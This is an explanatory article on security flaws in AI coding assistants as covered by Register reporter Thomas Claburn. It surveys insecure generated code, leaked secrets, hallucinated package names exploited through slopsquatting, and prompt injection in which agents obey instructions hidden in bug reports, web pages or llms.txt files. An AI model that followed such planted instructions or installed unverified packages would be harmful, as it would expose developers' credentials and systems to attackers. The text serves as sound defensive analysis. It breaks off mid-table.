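# Thomas Claburn's coverage of security flaws in AI coding assistants

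## Claburn's reporting and the tools it covers

Thomas Claburn is a senior reporter at The Register, a British technology news site, and covers software and cloud computing from San Francisco. Some of his reporting is about the security of coding assistants, tools that use a language model to suggest, write or explain code. The Register has reported four kinds of security problems with them. An assistant can write code that an attacker can exploit. It can leak a secret, meaning a credential such as a password, an API key or an access token. It can recommend a package (a bundle of reusable code) that doesn't exist, so a stranger can publish one under that name. Its chat and agent features can also follow instructions that an outsider has hidden in a file or a web page.

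Claburn came to the subject as a generalist. According to Live Forever Club's short profile, *Thomas Claburn*, he started in publishing in 1995, writes science fiction and occasionally codes. An older author biography, Dark Reading's *Thomas Claburn*, gives the year as 1996 and lists InformationWeek, Wired and Salon among the publications he had written for. He worked in film and television before journalism.

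### The record of his articles

This account of Claburn's articles relies on works that cite them. Those works cite two stories about coding assistants under his name, both about hallucinated packages, which are nonexistent packages that a model suggests by name.

Claburn's article "AI hallucinates software packages and devs download them – even if potentially poisoned with malware", published on 28 March 2024, reported a follow-up to research that the security firm Vulcan Cyber had published the year before. Ji, Jun and colleagues (2024) rely on the article in *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code*, a policy paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They write that some invented package names recur across models and uses, and that an attacker could publish malware under such a name and wait for developers to download it. Their endnote for the follow-up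 study cites only Claburn's article.

"LLMs can't stop making up software dependencies and sabotaging everything" followed on 12 April 2025. The attack got the name "slopsquatting" that same month. An attacker registers a hallucinated package name so that people who follow the model's advice install the attacker's code. In the article, Feross Aboukhadijeh, chief executive of the security firm Socket, warns that people who practise "vibe coding", or building software by describing it in ordinary language, may use the code without reviewing it, or the tool may install the package for them. Socket sells software that screens packages, so Aboukhadijeh has a commercial interest in the danger, and the measurements behind his warning are better evidence for it than the warning itself.

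Claburn also covers AI outside of coding. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025), a paper on chatbots and delusion, cites him for a case in which Anthropic's model Claude introduced errors into citations and the court noticed. Other Register reporters have also covered flaws in coding assistants. Tim Anderson and Katyanna Quach wrote the site's July 2021 story on GitHub Copilot's early faults, including secrets it had apparently leaked.

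Another Register story shows more clearly how the site puts together this kind of piece. The Register interviewed Raphaël Khoury, a researcher at the Université du Québec who had tested the security of programs that ChatGPT wrote. ThreatDown's *ChatGPT writes insecure code* reproduces part of the interview without naming the reporter. Khoury said he had already seen students use ChatGPT for programming, and that "having a tool that generates insecure code is really dangerous". The story therefore combines a published test with a researcher's opinion about how people will use the tool. The test can support a rate of insecure programs under set conditions, but it did not measure use in classrooms and workplaces, which Khoury's opinion is about.

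### From context to running code

GitHub Copilot made coding assistants popular. GitHub, the code-hosting company owned by Microsoft, announced it with OpenAI in June 2021. Hackaday's *GitHub Copilot and the Unfulfilled Promises of an Artificial Intelligence Future* (2021) describes how the preview version works. The developer installs an extension in the code editor and logs in. The extension sends the developer's code to a Microsoft data centre, where OpenAI's model Codex analyses it. Copilot can work from a comment describing what the next piece of code should do, sometimes along with a function signature, the line that gives a function's name and inputs. It displays any suggestions automatically, and the developer picks one or keeps typing.

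What Codex did with that context, and what later models do with theirs, is predict. The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Write c for the context and x₁, x₂ and so on for the tokens of a suggestion. The model gives the whole suggestion the probability

P(x₁, …, xₙ | c) = P(x₁ | c) · P(x₂ | c, x₁) · … · P(xₙ | c, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

and the tool composes its output one token at a time from the factors on the right. It usually chooses among the likely tokens with some randomness, so the same request can bring different code on a second try. No term in the formula stands for whether the code is safe, or whether a package that it names exists. *Hallucinating with AI* makes the point about generative models in general: they do not assess whether their outputs are true. An assistant that can search the web or run a test may well catch its own mistake, but that is an extra step,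 and somebody has to build it in.

The probabilities come from training on code that people wrote, most of it public. Ji and colleagues report that OpenAI made Codex by further training a version of its general model GPT-3 on 159 gigabytes of Python code from GitHub. They also report that The Stack, a dataset used to train several open models, contains 6 terabytes of code in 358 programming languages. Companies often disclose little about their other training data.

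Copilot's first version was closer to autocomplete than to conversation. Editors had offered completions for decades, according to *Generative AI in Software Development*, a June 2026 report by eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs large IT systems for borders, security and justice. Older systems completed little more than method names. Language models could write whole functions, and chat then let developers ask for explanations or explore an approach they did not yet understand. Early assistants used one file as context, while later ones search the whole repository, where a project's code is stored. RepoCoder, a research system from 2023, searched in a loop. It retrieved code similar to the unfinished passage, had the model draft a completion, and used the draft to search again. Wider context improves the suggestions but also exposes the model to more text written by other people.

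A coding agent is a coding assistant that can also run commands, edit files and install software. The model writes a command, the surrounding program runs it and adds the result to the context, and the model predicts the next step. eu-LISA's main example is Anthropic's Claude Code, released in early 2025. Devin and the AI-centred editor Cursor also offer agents. Copilot gained an agent mode in February 2025 that runs commands on the developer's own computer. In May 2025 GitHub added a second agent, which works in a cloud environment, drafts a set of changes and tags the developer to review them.

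This changes when a person looks at the code. With autocomplete, the developer approves each snippet before it enters the file, but an agent may have run code and installed packages before anyone reads a line. Reading a lot of code at once is also tiresome. eu-LISA cites an early study in which programmers tended to dismiss suggestions longer than about ten lines, sometimes after spending time reviewing them.

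It is hard to say how much developers trust the tools' output. In a 2023 industry survey cited by Ji and colleagues, 76% of 537 technology workers and managers said that AI code was more secure than human code. Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed nearly 50,000 developers and found that 46% distrusted the accuracy of AI tools. The two surveys used different questions, and neither measured what respondents did with the tools' suggestions.

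### Where the flaws enter

Suppose a developer asks a model for a Python script that saves customers' orders to a database, without mentioning hostile customers. The model may write a script that pastes whatever a customer types straight into a database command. The script will work in a quick test, but it will also let customers run database commands by typing them into the order form. Programmers call this SQL injection, and it has its own entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software weakness.

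Public code contains bugs and security holes, as *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) points out, and a model trained on it may reproduce them. A Reddit user quoted in *Security Concerns in Generative AI Coding Assistants* (2026) said Copilot is "likely to suggest code because it's common rather than good". Old code makes this worse, since a practice that was acceptable ten years ago may still dominate the examples. The benchmarks that model developers aim for have not helped much either. HumanEval, which OpenAI released with Codex, consists of 164 Python problems and checks whether the code works. Ji and colleagues argue that such benchmarks may encourage companies to put function ahead of security. They also describe the best-known early study, in which Hammond Pearce and colleagues found in 2021 that about 40% of the programs Copilot wrote for them were vulnerable.

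The order script also needs a password for the database. Programmers have left many passwords in public code, so a model trained on that code may write the script with the password in plain text. It may also output a real password that it memorised in training. *Security Concerns in Generative AI Coding Assistants* found that this kind of exposure was the most common worry in online discussions of Copilot. The finding is evidence of what developers fear, but it doesn't measure how often such exposure happens.

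Developers' secrets can also reach the vendor, because the context that the assistant sends to a server may include a file of credentials. Most mainstream vendors let business customers keep their data out of training, according to eu-LISA, but the logs that vendors keep for debugging and monitoring may contain prompts and pieces of code, some of which may later end up in training. A company's risk therefore depends partly on the terms of its contract with the vendor.

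The script will probably use a package to connect to the database. Python developers usually get packages from PyPI and JavaScript developers from npm, which are public registries where almost anyone can publish a package under any unused name. When the developer types an install command with a package's name, the installer downloads whatever the registry holds under that name, along with any other packages it depends on. *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* (2025) found that models tend to use third-party packages more often than the libraries that come with the language. Most of the dependencies these packages bring are transitive, meaning they are installed automatically and the developer does not see them in the code.

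A package's name in the registry can differ from the name a program uses to import it, and even people who study the problem can confuse the two. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) found that 26 names on his own earlier list of invented package names were correct import statements. After that correction, 3.6 to 5.0% of the package mentions from five current models still matched nothing in the live registries.

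When a model recommends a package that doesn't exist, the install command fails and the developer loses a minute, unless somebody has registered the name. An article from USENIX, the computing association, describes how an attacker can watch for a non-existent name that models recommend repeatedly, then publish a malicious package under it. The attack still requires the developer or the agent to run the command without checking who published the package.

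The remaining kind of flaw is prompt injection, in which someone places text in material a model reads and the model follows it as an instruction. The model receives the developer's request, the project's files and any fetched web pages as one sequence of tokens. Ji and colleagues warn that a model which consults outside pages may be unable to tell legitimate instructions from malicious ones, and that a hidden instruction could make it call a particular package or follow an insecure pattern. CamoLeak, a 2025 flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat, showed that chat features are vulnerable if they read anything a stranger can write to.

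Security flaws matter more in agents, because an agent can act on the model's output as well as display it. To be useful, agents need access to files, the command line and often the web. Many also connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between AI assistants and other software. eu-LISA argues that these connections remove the protection companies had from keeping their systems separate, so one compromised MCP server may affect several systems. An agent working on the order script might open a bug report from a member of the public, find an instruction to send the database password to some address, and have the permissions to do it.

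## Insecure code and leaked secrets in what assistants write

Take again the script that handles customers' orders, and suppose it has to look up the orders of one customer. A common way to write this in Python joins pieces of text into a database command:

```python
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'"
cursor.execute(query)
```

If the customer types `Smith`, the database looks for orders under that name and returns them. If the customer types `' OR '1'='1`, the database receives this:

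```sql
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '' OR '1'='1'
```

The first quotation mark that the customer typed ends the name early, so the database reads the rest as part of the command. Since '1'='1' is true for every row in the table, the customer gets everybody's orders. This is SQL injection, and the cure takes one line:

```python
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?", (name,))
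```

Programmers call this a parameterised query. The question mark is a placeholder for the name, and the database receives the command and the name separately, so it never treats the name as a command. With the same attack, the database now searches for a customer named `' OR '1'='1` and finds none.

Both versions work for Smith, and public code contains many examples of each. A developer who asks for "the customer's orders" hasn't said which version to write. Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, note that Codex then produces the most likely completion rather than the best one. As a result, outdated practices persist. Programmers once thought MD5, a way of scrambling stored passwords, was secure. They have since dropped it, but old code still uses it and Copilot kept suggesting it.

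GitHub and OpenAI knew about the problem when Copilot came out. GitHub acknowledged in its material that the training code included "insecure coding patterns" which Copilot might reproduce, and it advised developers to use testing, security tools and their own judgment. In its technical report on Codex, OpenAI looked at one type of weakness, poor encryption settings, and said that a larger study was needed, which Pearce and colleagues carried out.

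### What "40% vulnerable" measures

The researchers wrote 89 scenarios, each an unfinished program for Copilot to complete. Of these, 54 were in Python or C and covered 18 of the weaknesses on the CWE list of the 25 most dangerous. Another 17 were variations on one SQL task, and 18 asked for hardware designs in Verilog. They requested 25 suggestions per scenario and threw out duplicates and code that would not compile, which left 1,689 programs. They checked each one by hand or with CodeQL, GitHub's own code scanner, and found that about 40% were vulnerable. The rate was 50% for C and 38% for Python in the 54 main scenarios, and 28% for Verilog.

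The researchers designed each scenario so that a naive answer could contain the weakness, which means the 40% failure rate does not apply to all Copilot code. If one task in ten allowed such a weakness and the others did not, 4% of the code would be vulnerable at that rate. The study did not measure how often real tasks allow one. *Unsafe Code Still a Hurdle Copilot Must Clear*, a commentary published alongside a later version of the paper, adds that the test programs were synthetic and that the rate in practice might differ.

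Some of the study's choices, though, lower its count of insecure programs. The researchers checked each program only for the weakness its scenario was meant to test, so a program they passed could have a different one. They also counted code as safe if it built a dangerous query but did not run it. They did not test whether an attacker could exploit the weaknesses they found.

The SQL variations are more useful than the headline figure because they show what changes the rate of vulnerable code. The results below come from the later version of *Asleep at the Keyboard?*.

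| Change to the prompt | Programs | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 6 |
| Safe database function added above | 18 | 0 |
| Unsafe database function added above | 18 | 17 |
| "In a secure manner" added to the comment | 25 | 10 |
| Comment removed | 25 | 13 |

The samples are small, but the difference between 0 out of 18 and 17 out of 18 is unlikely to be due to chance. Copilot largely copied the coding practices already in the file it was working in, and a general request for security did not help.

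Two years later, Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code*, repeated the Python part of the original study with a newer Copilot. The share of vulnerable suggestions fell from 36.5% to 27.3%, which they attributed to better filtering. In three scenarios that invited a hard-coded credential, none of the 47 suggestions contained one. Results for SQL injection were mixed, with vulnerable suggestions falling from 8 of 12 to none of 16 in one scenario but rising from 12 of 25 to 19 of 27 in another. The two overall percentages are not fully comparable because the team used a stricter test for duplicates than the original study.

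### Whether people catch the mistakes

A vulnerable suggestion does no harm if the developer rejects it, so Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) tested people in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* In the study, 33 participants had an assistant based on Codex, 14 had none, and all could search the web. Most participants were students. The analysis covers five tasks, including encrypting a message, restricting which files a program may open, and adding a row to a database.

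On four of the five tasks, the group with the assistant wrote fewer secure answers. For signing a message, 3% of the assisted answers were secure, compared with 21% of the unassisted ones. For restricting file access, the figures were 12% and 29%. Results on the fifth task, in C, were mixed.

According to the paper's text, 36% of the assisted group wrote code open to SQL injection, against 7% of the control group, though its table gives 21% for the control group. That group had 14 people, so the figures mean either one person or three. If it was three, the gap between the groups could easily be chance. The pooled analysis, which adjusts for experience and training, gives p = 0.056 for the effect of having the assistant. That is just above the usual 0.05 threshold, so the abstract's "significantly less secure" is a bit strong. The direction is plausible, but the study is too small to show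 how large the effect is.

The findings on trust are harder to dismiss. On every task, participants with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than the control group rated theirs. Within the assisted group, participants with insecure answers tended to trust the assistant more. On the file-access task, their trust ratings averaged 4.0, against 1.5 for those with secure answers. One participant tested the signing code and it passed, but the tests only checked whether the code worked.

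A second user study, by Sandoval and colleagues, had more favorable results for the assistants. People using one made critical security errors at a rate no more than 10% above the control group's. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) calls the two studies' conclusions partly conflicting. They may conflict less than it seems, because Sandoval's participants worked only in C, the one language where Perry and colleagues also found no clear effect.

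### Code that reached real projects

Fu, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects*, looked at code that developers had kept. They searched GitHub for comments and project descriptions that credited Copilot, CodeWhisperer or Codeium, and collected 733 Python and JavaScript snippets, 672 of them from Copilot. They ran two scanners on each snippet and checked the warnings by hand.

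Two hundred snippets, or 27.3% of the total, contained 628 weaknesses. Poor random numbers were the most common type, with 114 cases, while SQL injection made up 27. How much a weakness matters depends on the program. A predictable random number is serious in a login token but harmless in a dice game, and about 16% of the Python files were for games.

This figure is closer to ordinary use than the 40%, but developers who credit Copilot in a comment may not be typical, and most of the projects were small and little known. Many of the "snippets" were whole files, which have more room for mistakes. The sample also had no human code for comparison, though Fu and colleagues cite work by Asare and colleagues, who found that Copilot was not as bad as human developers at introducing vulnerabilities. A larger scan by Schreiber and Tippe, *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026), found a lower rate, with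 a detectable weakness in 12.1% of 7,703 GitHub files credited to AI tools and Python the worst language.

GitHub says Copilot's users "are responsible for ensuring the security and quality of their code". It also sells them a tool that can help, Copilot Chat, so Fu and colleagues asked it to repair 295 of the weaknesses. Its built-in fix command removed 19.3%. Asking Chat whether the code had a security weakness removed 31.8%. Pasting in the scanner's warnings, which told it exactly what was wrong, raised that to 55.5%, but someone has to run the scanner first.

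CodeRabbit, a company that sells automated code review, published its *State of AI vs Human Code Generation Report* in December 2025. It analysed 470 pull requests, or proposed sets of changes, from open-source projects, of which 320 were co-written by AI and 150 were written by people alone. ITPro's *AI is creating more software flaws* gives the averages as 10.83 issues per AI pull request and 6.45 per human one. Most of those issues were unrelated to security. Osmani puts the AI rate for security issues at 1.5 to 2 times the human rate in *Agentic Code Review*, and warns that CodeRabbit has a commercial interest in the subject.

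CodeRabbit counted issues per pull request, so if the pull requests written with AI were longer, they would contain more issues even at the same quality per line. Developers may also give AI different kinds of work than they do themselves. The gap is large enough to take seriously as a warning to reviewers, but it can't show that the same developer would have written safer code for the same task without AI.

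### Newer models and coding agents

Veracode, which sells code scanning, has the longest run of comparable tests. It gives a model a function with a piece missing and a comment describing what should go there, and asks it to fill the gap. The 80 tasks cover four weaknesses in four languages, with five tasks for each combination. Every task has a safe solution and an unsafe one, and the prompt doesn't mention security. Veracode's own scanner then checks the code.

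In July 2025 the average model chose the safe solution 55% of the time. The October update to Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini had reached 72% and GPT-5 70%, while most models from other companies stayed between 50 and 59%. Veracode suggested that OpenAI might have trained its models on security tasks, and that models which reason before answering might be reviewing their own code. The version of GPT-5 without reasoning scored only 52%, which fits the suggestion about reasoning. Newer models were also somewhat better at avoiding SQL injection.

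The improvement did not spread. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (July 2026) reports an average pass rate of 56%, with GPT-5.5 in first place at 68%. Reasoning models averaged 56% and the others 51%. Python code passed 63% of the time and Java 30%. On a test of 80 tasks, a difference of a few points between two models means very little, but an average that hardly moves across more than 100 models is a solid result. It is narrower than the company's statement that nearly half of AI-generated code fails security tests, because Veracode, like Pearce, picked tasks where a model could go wrong.

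Veracode also tested models on their own, without the tools that let a coding agent run a scanner or write a test for SQL injection, which might make its code more secure. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) gave 450 tasks to six agents built on leading models. The agents completed most of the tasks but secured few of them, and taking more steps did not help. They did worst where security depended on an unstated policy, such as a rule that customers may see only their own orders.

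*SecureVibe* (2026) compared the steps agents took when writing secure and insecure code, and found that those that wrote insecure code usually failed to plan or test for security requirements that the request left implicit. This suggests that much of the problem is that agents don't check for requirements they aren't explicitly given. If so, a developer who spells out the requirement should get safer code, much as Copilot Chat made better repairs when it had the scanner's warnings.

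Agents also read far more of a project than the first Copilot did, which again raises the question of whether they repeat flaws in nearby code. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) tests this in real C and C++ projects, at places with known memory flaws, and finds that they do. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) covers 675 AI-written changes that dealt with security, and in some of them the agents still built database queries by unsafely joining strings.

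### Secrets from the training data

A model can repeat a secret from its training data, just as it can repeat a bad coding habit. Suppose a key consists of 16 random capital letters and digits. There are 36¹⁶ such keys, or about 8 × 10²⁴, so a model would practically never guess a real one. But if the key appeared often in the training data, each part of it makes the next part very likely, and the model may write out the whole key when completing similar code. The model has also learned what keys generally look like, so it can make up a string that has the right opening and length but was never a real key.

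Huang and colleagues tried to tell these cases apart in *Your Code Secret Belongs to Me* (2023), first released as *Do Not Give Away My Secrets*. They took files from GitHub that contained credentials, removed the credentials, and asked Copilot and Amazon's CodeWhisperer to fill the gaps. Then they discarded strings that had the wrong format, were not random enough, followed an obvious pattern or included ordinary words such as "EXAMPLE".

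The researchers classed 2,702 of Copilot's 8,127 suggestions and 129 of CodeWhisperer's 736 as "valid". GitGuardian's *Yes GitHub Copilot Can Leak Secrets* explains that this means only that the strings could realistically be secrets. The term has caused confusion, and Majdinasab and colleagues cite the work as having found over 2,000 hard-coded credentials in Copilot's code, which considerably overstates what it showed.

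The researchers found 200 of Copilot's 2,702 strings on GitHub, about 7%. Chance can't explain these matches, so they are good evidence of memorisation. Only two keys worked, and both were examples from the documentation of Stripe, a payments company, so the experiment exposed no private account. Others may also be live, because the researchers tried only credentials that were not sensitive. Testing a stranger's key could mean breaking into an account.

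The prompts were also about as likely to produce a leak as they could be, since each came from a file that had held a credential. The 33% pass rate therefore does not measure how often a developer would see a secret in normal work. A key in a public file is already exposed, but Copilot adds the risk that someone will receive it without looking for it, perhaps after the owner has deleted the file. Revoking the key addresses both the original exposure and the risk from Copilot.

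GitHub and Amazon offer filters for suggestions that match public code. These seem better suited to long copied passages than to keys, because a key is short and can appear in otherwise new code. Such filters can't help with secrets the assistant picks up from the developer's own files.

Agents have made that second route more important. Endor Labs' *Secrets in AI Generated Code* argues that a developer leaks a secret by committing it to a repository, whereas an agent can leak the same secret in four ways during one task, only one of which leaves a trace in the repository. Endor Labs sells security tools, and it describes how these leaks can happen without saying how often they do. Still, a company that scans only its repositories would miss the other three kinds of leak, as well as any secret that an attacker steals through the assistant's chat.

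## Invented package names and slopsquatting

The order script needs a package to connect to its database, and the model writing the script may name one that doesn't exist. Joseph Spracklen, a cybersecurity researcher who has measured how often this happens, explains the cause in *Nonsense and Malicious Packages* in Communications of the ACM. Only a limited number of packages exist, and a model writes a name one token at a time, so it can pick opening tokens that no real package name starts with. Because models seldom answer that they don't know, it finishes the name anyway.

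Few of these names closely resemble real ones. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) found that 13.4% of the invented Python names differed from the name of a real Python package by at most two characters. Another 8.7% were the names of real JavaScript packages, so the model had mixed up the languages.

An attack works only if the model repeats the invented name and an attacker registers it before a developer or coding agent installs it. Registering takes only an email address, since neither PyPI nor npm reviews first-time uploads. A package can contain a script that npm runs automatically during installation, so the attack can work even if nobody runs the finished program.

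Gooding (2025), writing for Socket, credits the word "slopsquatting" to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation and says that open-source developer Andrew Nesbitt popularised it. Willison (2025) recorded Nesbitt's definition on 12 April, the day of Claburn's second article. The word plays on typosquatting, in which an attacker registers a name such as "lodahs" to catch people who meant to type "lodash". In a related attack, dependency confusion, the attacker learns the name of a company's internal package and publishes a public one under the same name, which the company's installer may fetch by mistake. Slopsquatting uses a name invented by the model, so it doesn't depend on a typing error or a leaked name.

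### Lanyado's empty package

In March 2024, Claburn reported that AI models kept suggesting the command `pip install huggingface-cli`, although no package had that name. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, has a command-line tool called huggingface-cli, but the tool comes in a different package, installed with `pip install -U "huggingface_hub[cli]"`. Bar Lanyado, a researcher at the security firm Lasso Security, published an empty package under the name the models had suggested.

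In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Lanyado reports that his package received more than 30,000 "authentic" downloads in three months. He also published an empty package under a nonsense name to estimate how many downloads came from automated scanners. On GitHub, he found several large companies that used or recommended the first package. The README, or introductory page, of an Alibaba research project included instructions to install it.

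A download count records how often machines fetched a file, which can far exceed the number of people involved. A company's build system may reinstall the same package every time somebody changes the code. The nonsense name is a useful but imperfect control, since a name that resembles a popular tool may attract more automated traffic. The count also doesn't show why anyone wanted the package. Some people may have followed a model's advice, while others may have guessed the name from the command or copied it from a README. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives a lower figure of 15,000 downloads and notes that their cause is unclear.

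The test showed that a stranger could register a package under a name that models recommended, and that many machines would install it. According to the README, at least one research team also passed the name on. It is not known whether the team got the name from a model.

Lanyado also measured how often models invented packages, and his rates were high: 22.2% for GPT-3.5, 24.2% for GPT-4, 29.1% for Cohere's model and 64.5% for Google's Gemini. Spracklen and colleagues got 5.76% for GPT-3.5 and 4.05% for GPT-4. Much of the gap probably comes from what each study counted. Spracklen's rate is the share of package mentions that are invented. Lanyado's earlier study counted questions that produced at least one invented package, and IDC, a market research firm, reads his Gemini figure the same way. If each mention has a chance p of being invented, and an answer names n packages independently,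 the chance of at least one invention is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 5% and n = 5, that is 23%. The same model could therefore produce both sets of results.

Lanyado also asked different questions. He used only "how to" questions, chosen to draw out a package, and covered five programming languages. For Go and .NET, the models invented many names that an attacker could not have used, because Go packages live at web addresses that often already have an owner, and .NET's registry reserves prefixes such as "Microsoft".

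### How often models invent packages

Spracklen and colleagues ran 16 models on Python and JavaScript tasks and collected 576,000 code samples. Half of the prompts were questions from Stack Overflow, and a model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages. The researchers took package names from any install commands in the answers, then asked each model which packages its code needed and which ones would suit the task. They counted a name as invented if it was missing from the registries' January 2024 lists.

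The models named 2.23 million packages, and 19.7% of them did not exist. Thirteen of the 16 models were open, and they invented 21.7% of the packages they named. The three commercial models, all from OpenAI, invented 5.2% of theirs. The overall figure, which people still quote as "nearly one in five", therefore mostly describes the open models.

These rates could be off in either direction. If attackers had already registered some invented names, the researchers would have counted those as real, so they call their figures a lower bound. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* that earlier methods can mistake a language's built-in modules for invented packages, because no registry lists them. In their tests, this error reached 9.4 percentage points for Python. Churilov checked for this error in his replication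 of Spracklen's study and found no cases of it.

For an attacker, how reliably a model repeats an invented name matters more than how often it invents names overall. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. For 43% of these prompts the name came back all ten times, and for 39% it never did. Most invented names (81%) were unique to one model, so an attacker would do best to study the model that the intended victims use.

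Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. In the corrected results he published in November 2026, invented names made up 3.6 to 5.0% of mentions, close to the rates for commercial models in 2024. DeepSeek, the only open model he tested, did not show the large gap previously found between open and commercial models. Every model invented names more often for Python than for JavaScript, the reverse of the earlier result. The prompts had been public since January 2025, so the models may have trained on them, which would make the rates misleadingly low. He did not test coding agents that can look up a package before recommending it.

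All five models invented 104 package names in common, down from 127 before Churilov's correction. These names are the most valuable to an attacker because one package could reach users of every model in the study. Fifty-four of them differ by one character from the name of a registered package and would pass for ordinary typosquats.

He then checked how many of the invented names people had registered. Of the 2,282 names that did not exist when the models produced them, 25 (roughly 1%) had a package about six months later. His list of shared names had accidentally been public for nearly all of that time, and he used the mistake as an experiment. People registered 1 of the 104 names on the list and 24 of the other 2,178, so publishing the list had no visible effect. But the test was small and could only have detected a jump from about 1% to 10%.

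At least one of the 25 new packages contained malware, and npm removed it. Churilov did not inspect the contents of 22 others, so more may be malicious, although some could be names reserved by researchers or defenders. At least 23 other names that the models suggested had hosted malware before he ran his tests. npm now holds 13 of those names, which keeps attackers from reusing them.

### What the rates add up to

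Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate of invented package names in Churilov's study. Its 39,969 answers mentioned packages about 30,200 times, and 1,098 of those mentions, or 3.63%, were invented. Many were repeats, leaving only 605 different names. At the 1% registration rate, which applies to names rather than mentions, six or seven of the 605 would be registered after six months. If the model mentions those names as often as the other invented ones, they account for about 12 of the 30,200 mentions, or one in 2,500.

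A developer who tried to install every package the model mentioned would therefore get an error more than 1,000 times and a stranger's package about 12 times. Malware was confirmed in only one of the 25 registered packages, so on average about 0.5 of those 12 installs would be confirmed malware. This is a minimum estimate of malicious installs, because most of the 25 packages were not checked.

The danger looks larger from the attacker's side, because an attacker can choose which name to register, and registration is free. The 104 shared names make up less than 5% of all the invented names but 42% of the mentions of invented names (2,699 of 6,363). On average, each shared name came up 26 times in 199,840 answers, or about once in every 7,700. At that rate, a million answers a day would include the name about 130 times, though everyday requests may produce it more or less often than the study's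 prompts did.

### Whether anyone has attacked this way

To document a deliberate slopsquatting attack, an investigator would have to show that a model produced the package name before anyone registered it, that the attacker chose the name for that reason, and that a victim installed the package on a model's advice. No public case seems to have evidence for all three.

The best-known suspected case of slopsquatting is PhantomRaven, a set of 126 npm packages with more than 86,000 downloads. Koi Security, the firm that exposed it in October 2025, argued that its author had chosen names that models hallucinate. One was "unused-imports", which resembles the real package "eslint-plugin-unused-imports", but a person could shorten that name as easily as a model could. Koi Security inferred the link to hallucination from how the names looked and did not publish any model output that contained them.

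In *The Return of PhantomRaven*, written for Endor Labs, Misal and Raj (2026) traced 88 more packages to the same author. They also call the campaign slopsquatting, but describe some of the names as a bet that developers would forget to type a prefix, which is a human mistake. The author told them the packages were research with no malicious intent. Misal and Raj had doubted this because the packages collected more data than a test needed and gave users no notice of an experiment. They later softened their wording and write that the packages do not appear to have taken any actual secrets.

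Churchill (2026), in *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist*, describes a coding agent that recommended an invented package to an engineer at the software firm Softjourn. An attacker had already published malware under that name. The engineer looked at the project's page, saw that it was a few days old with almost no downloads, and stopped. The account is second-hand and doesn't establish that the attacker got the name from a model.

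Researchers have shown that the steps work. In January 2026, Charlie Eriksen of the security firm Aikido registered react-codeshift, a name that coding agents had made up by blending the names of two real packages, react-codemod and jscodeshift. 張 (2026) writes in *幽靈依賴* ("Phantom Dependencies") that 237 GitHub repositories then downloaded it. Repositories store code, so that number may instead count projects that mention the name. In July, Kovacs (2026) reported in *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* that researchers had used invented names to run their own code through popular AI assistants.

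A related test in August used a package name found on websites rather than one invented by a model. Many websites now publish a file called llms.txt to guide AI agents, and researchers found files that pointed to names nobody had registered. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports 120 affected domains. The researchers registered one of the package names, and according to The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026), a Fortune 500 company's coding agent contacted their server in less than an hour. This is good evidence for the last step of slopsquatting, since an agent that installs a package named on a website could also install one whose name its own model invented.

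### Claburn's two headlines

The 2024 headline is fairly accurate. Models did hallucinate packages, and people or their machines did download one. "Devs download them" goes a little beyond the evidence, because Lanyado's count doesn't distinguish developers who followed a model's advice from everyone else. The malware was hypothetical, as the word "potentially" indicates, and Lanyado's package was empty.

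The 2025 headline claim that "LLMs can't stop making up software dependencies" was still true of the models that Churilov tested a year later. The rest of the headline, "sabotaging everything", is an exaggeration. Nearly all invented names lead only to a failed install, and eighteen months after the article there is one confirmed case of malware under a newly registered name, with no known victim. The article's warning about people who install packages without checking them has held up better, since coding agents now do this routinely.

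### Replies and defences

Spracklen and colleagues sent their results to OpenAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral AI. All four replied that they would consider the research for future models.

PyPI's security team told Churilov that its naming rules and list of banned names already blocked many of the names he had reported, but that outsiders could still register 41. Socket reviewed his 18 npm names and judged that 12 of them could still be registered. Churilov had trouble reaching npm itself because its security mailbox no longer took outside reports and its support portal sent him to a bug-bounty programme that did not suit academic findings.

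Checking that a package exists before installing it doesn't protect a developer if an attacker has already registered the invented name, as Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) point out in *Package Hallucinations*. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the wrong names from small models running on a developer's own computer already existed on PyPI as low-quality squats or lookalikes. Churilov's 1% is much lower partly because he left out names that already had a package when the models produced them.

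Another approach is to make the model invent fewer names. Spracklen and colleagues tried three ways to do this on two open models. Retrieval adds descriptions of relevant real packages to the prompt. With self-refinement, the researchers ask the model whether the packages it named are valid, and have it try again if it answers no. Fine-tuning trains the model further on answers that contain only real packages. The table gives the share of packages that were still invented.

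| Defence | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 26.3% |
| Retrieval | 12.2% | 13.4% |
| Self-refinement | 13.0% | 25.5% |
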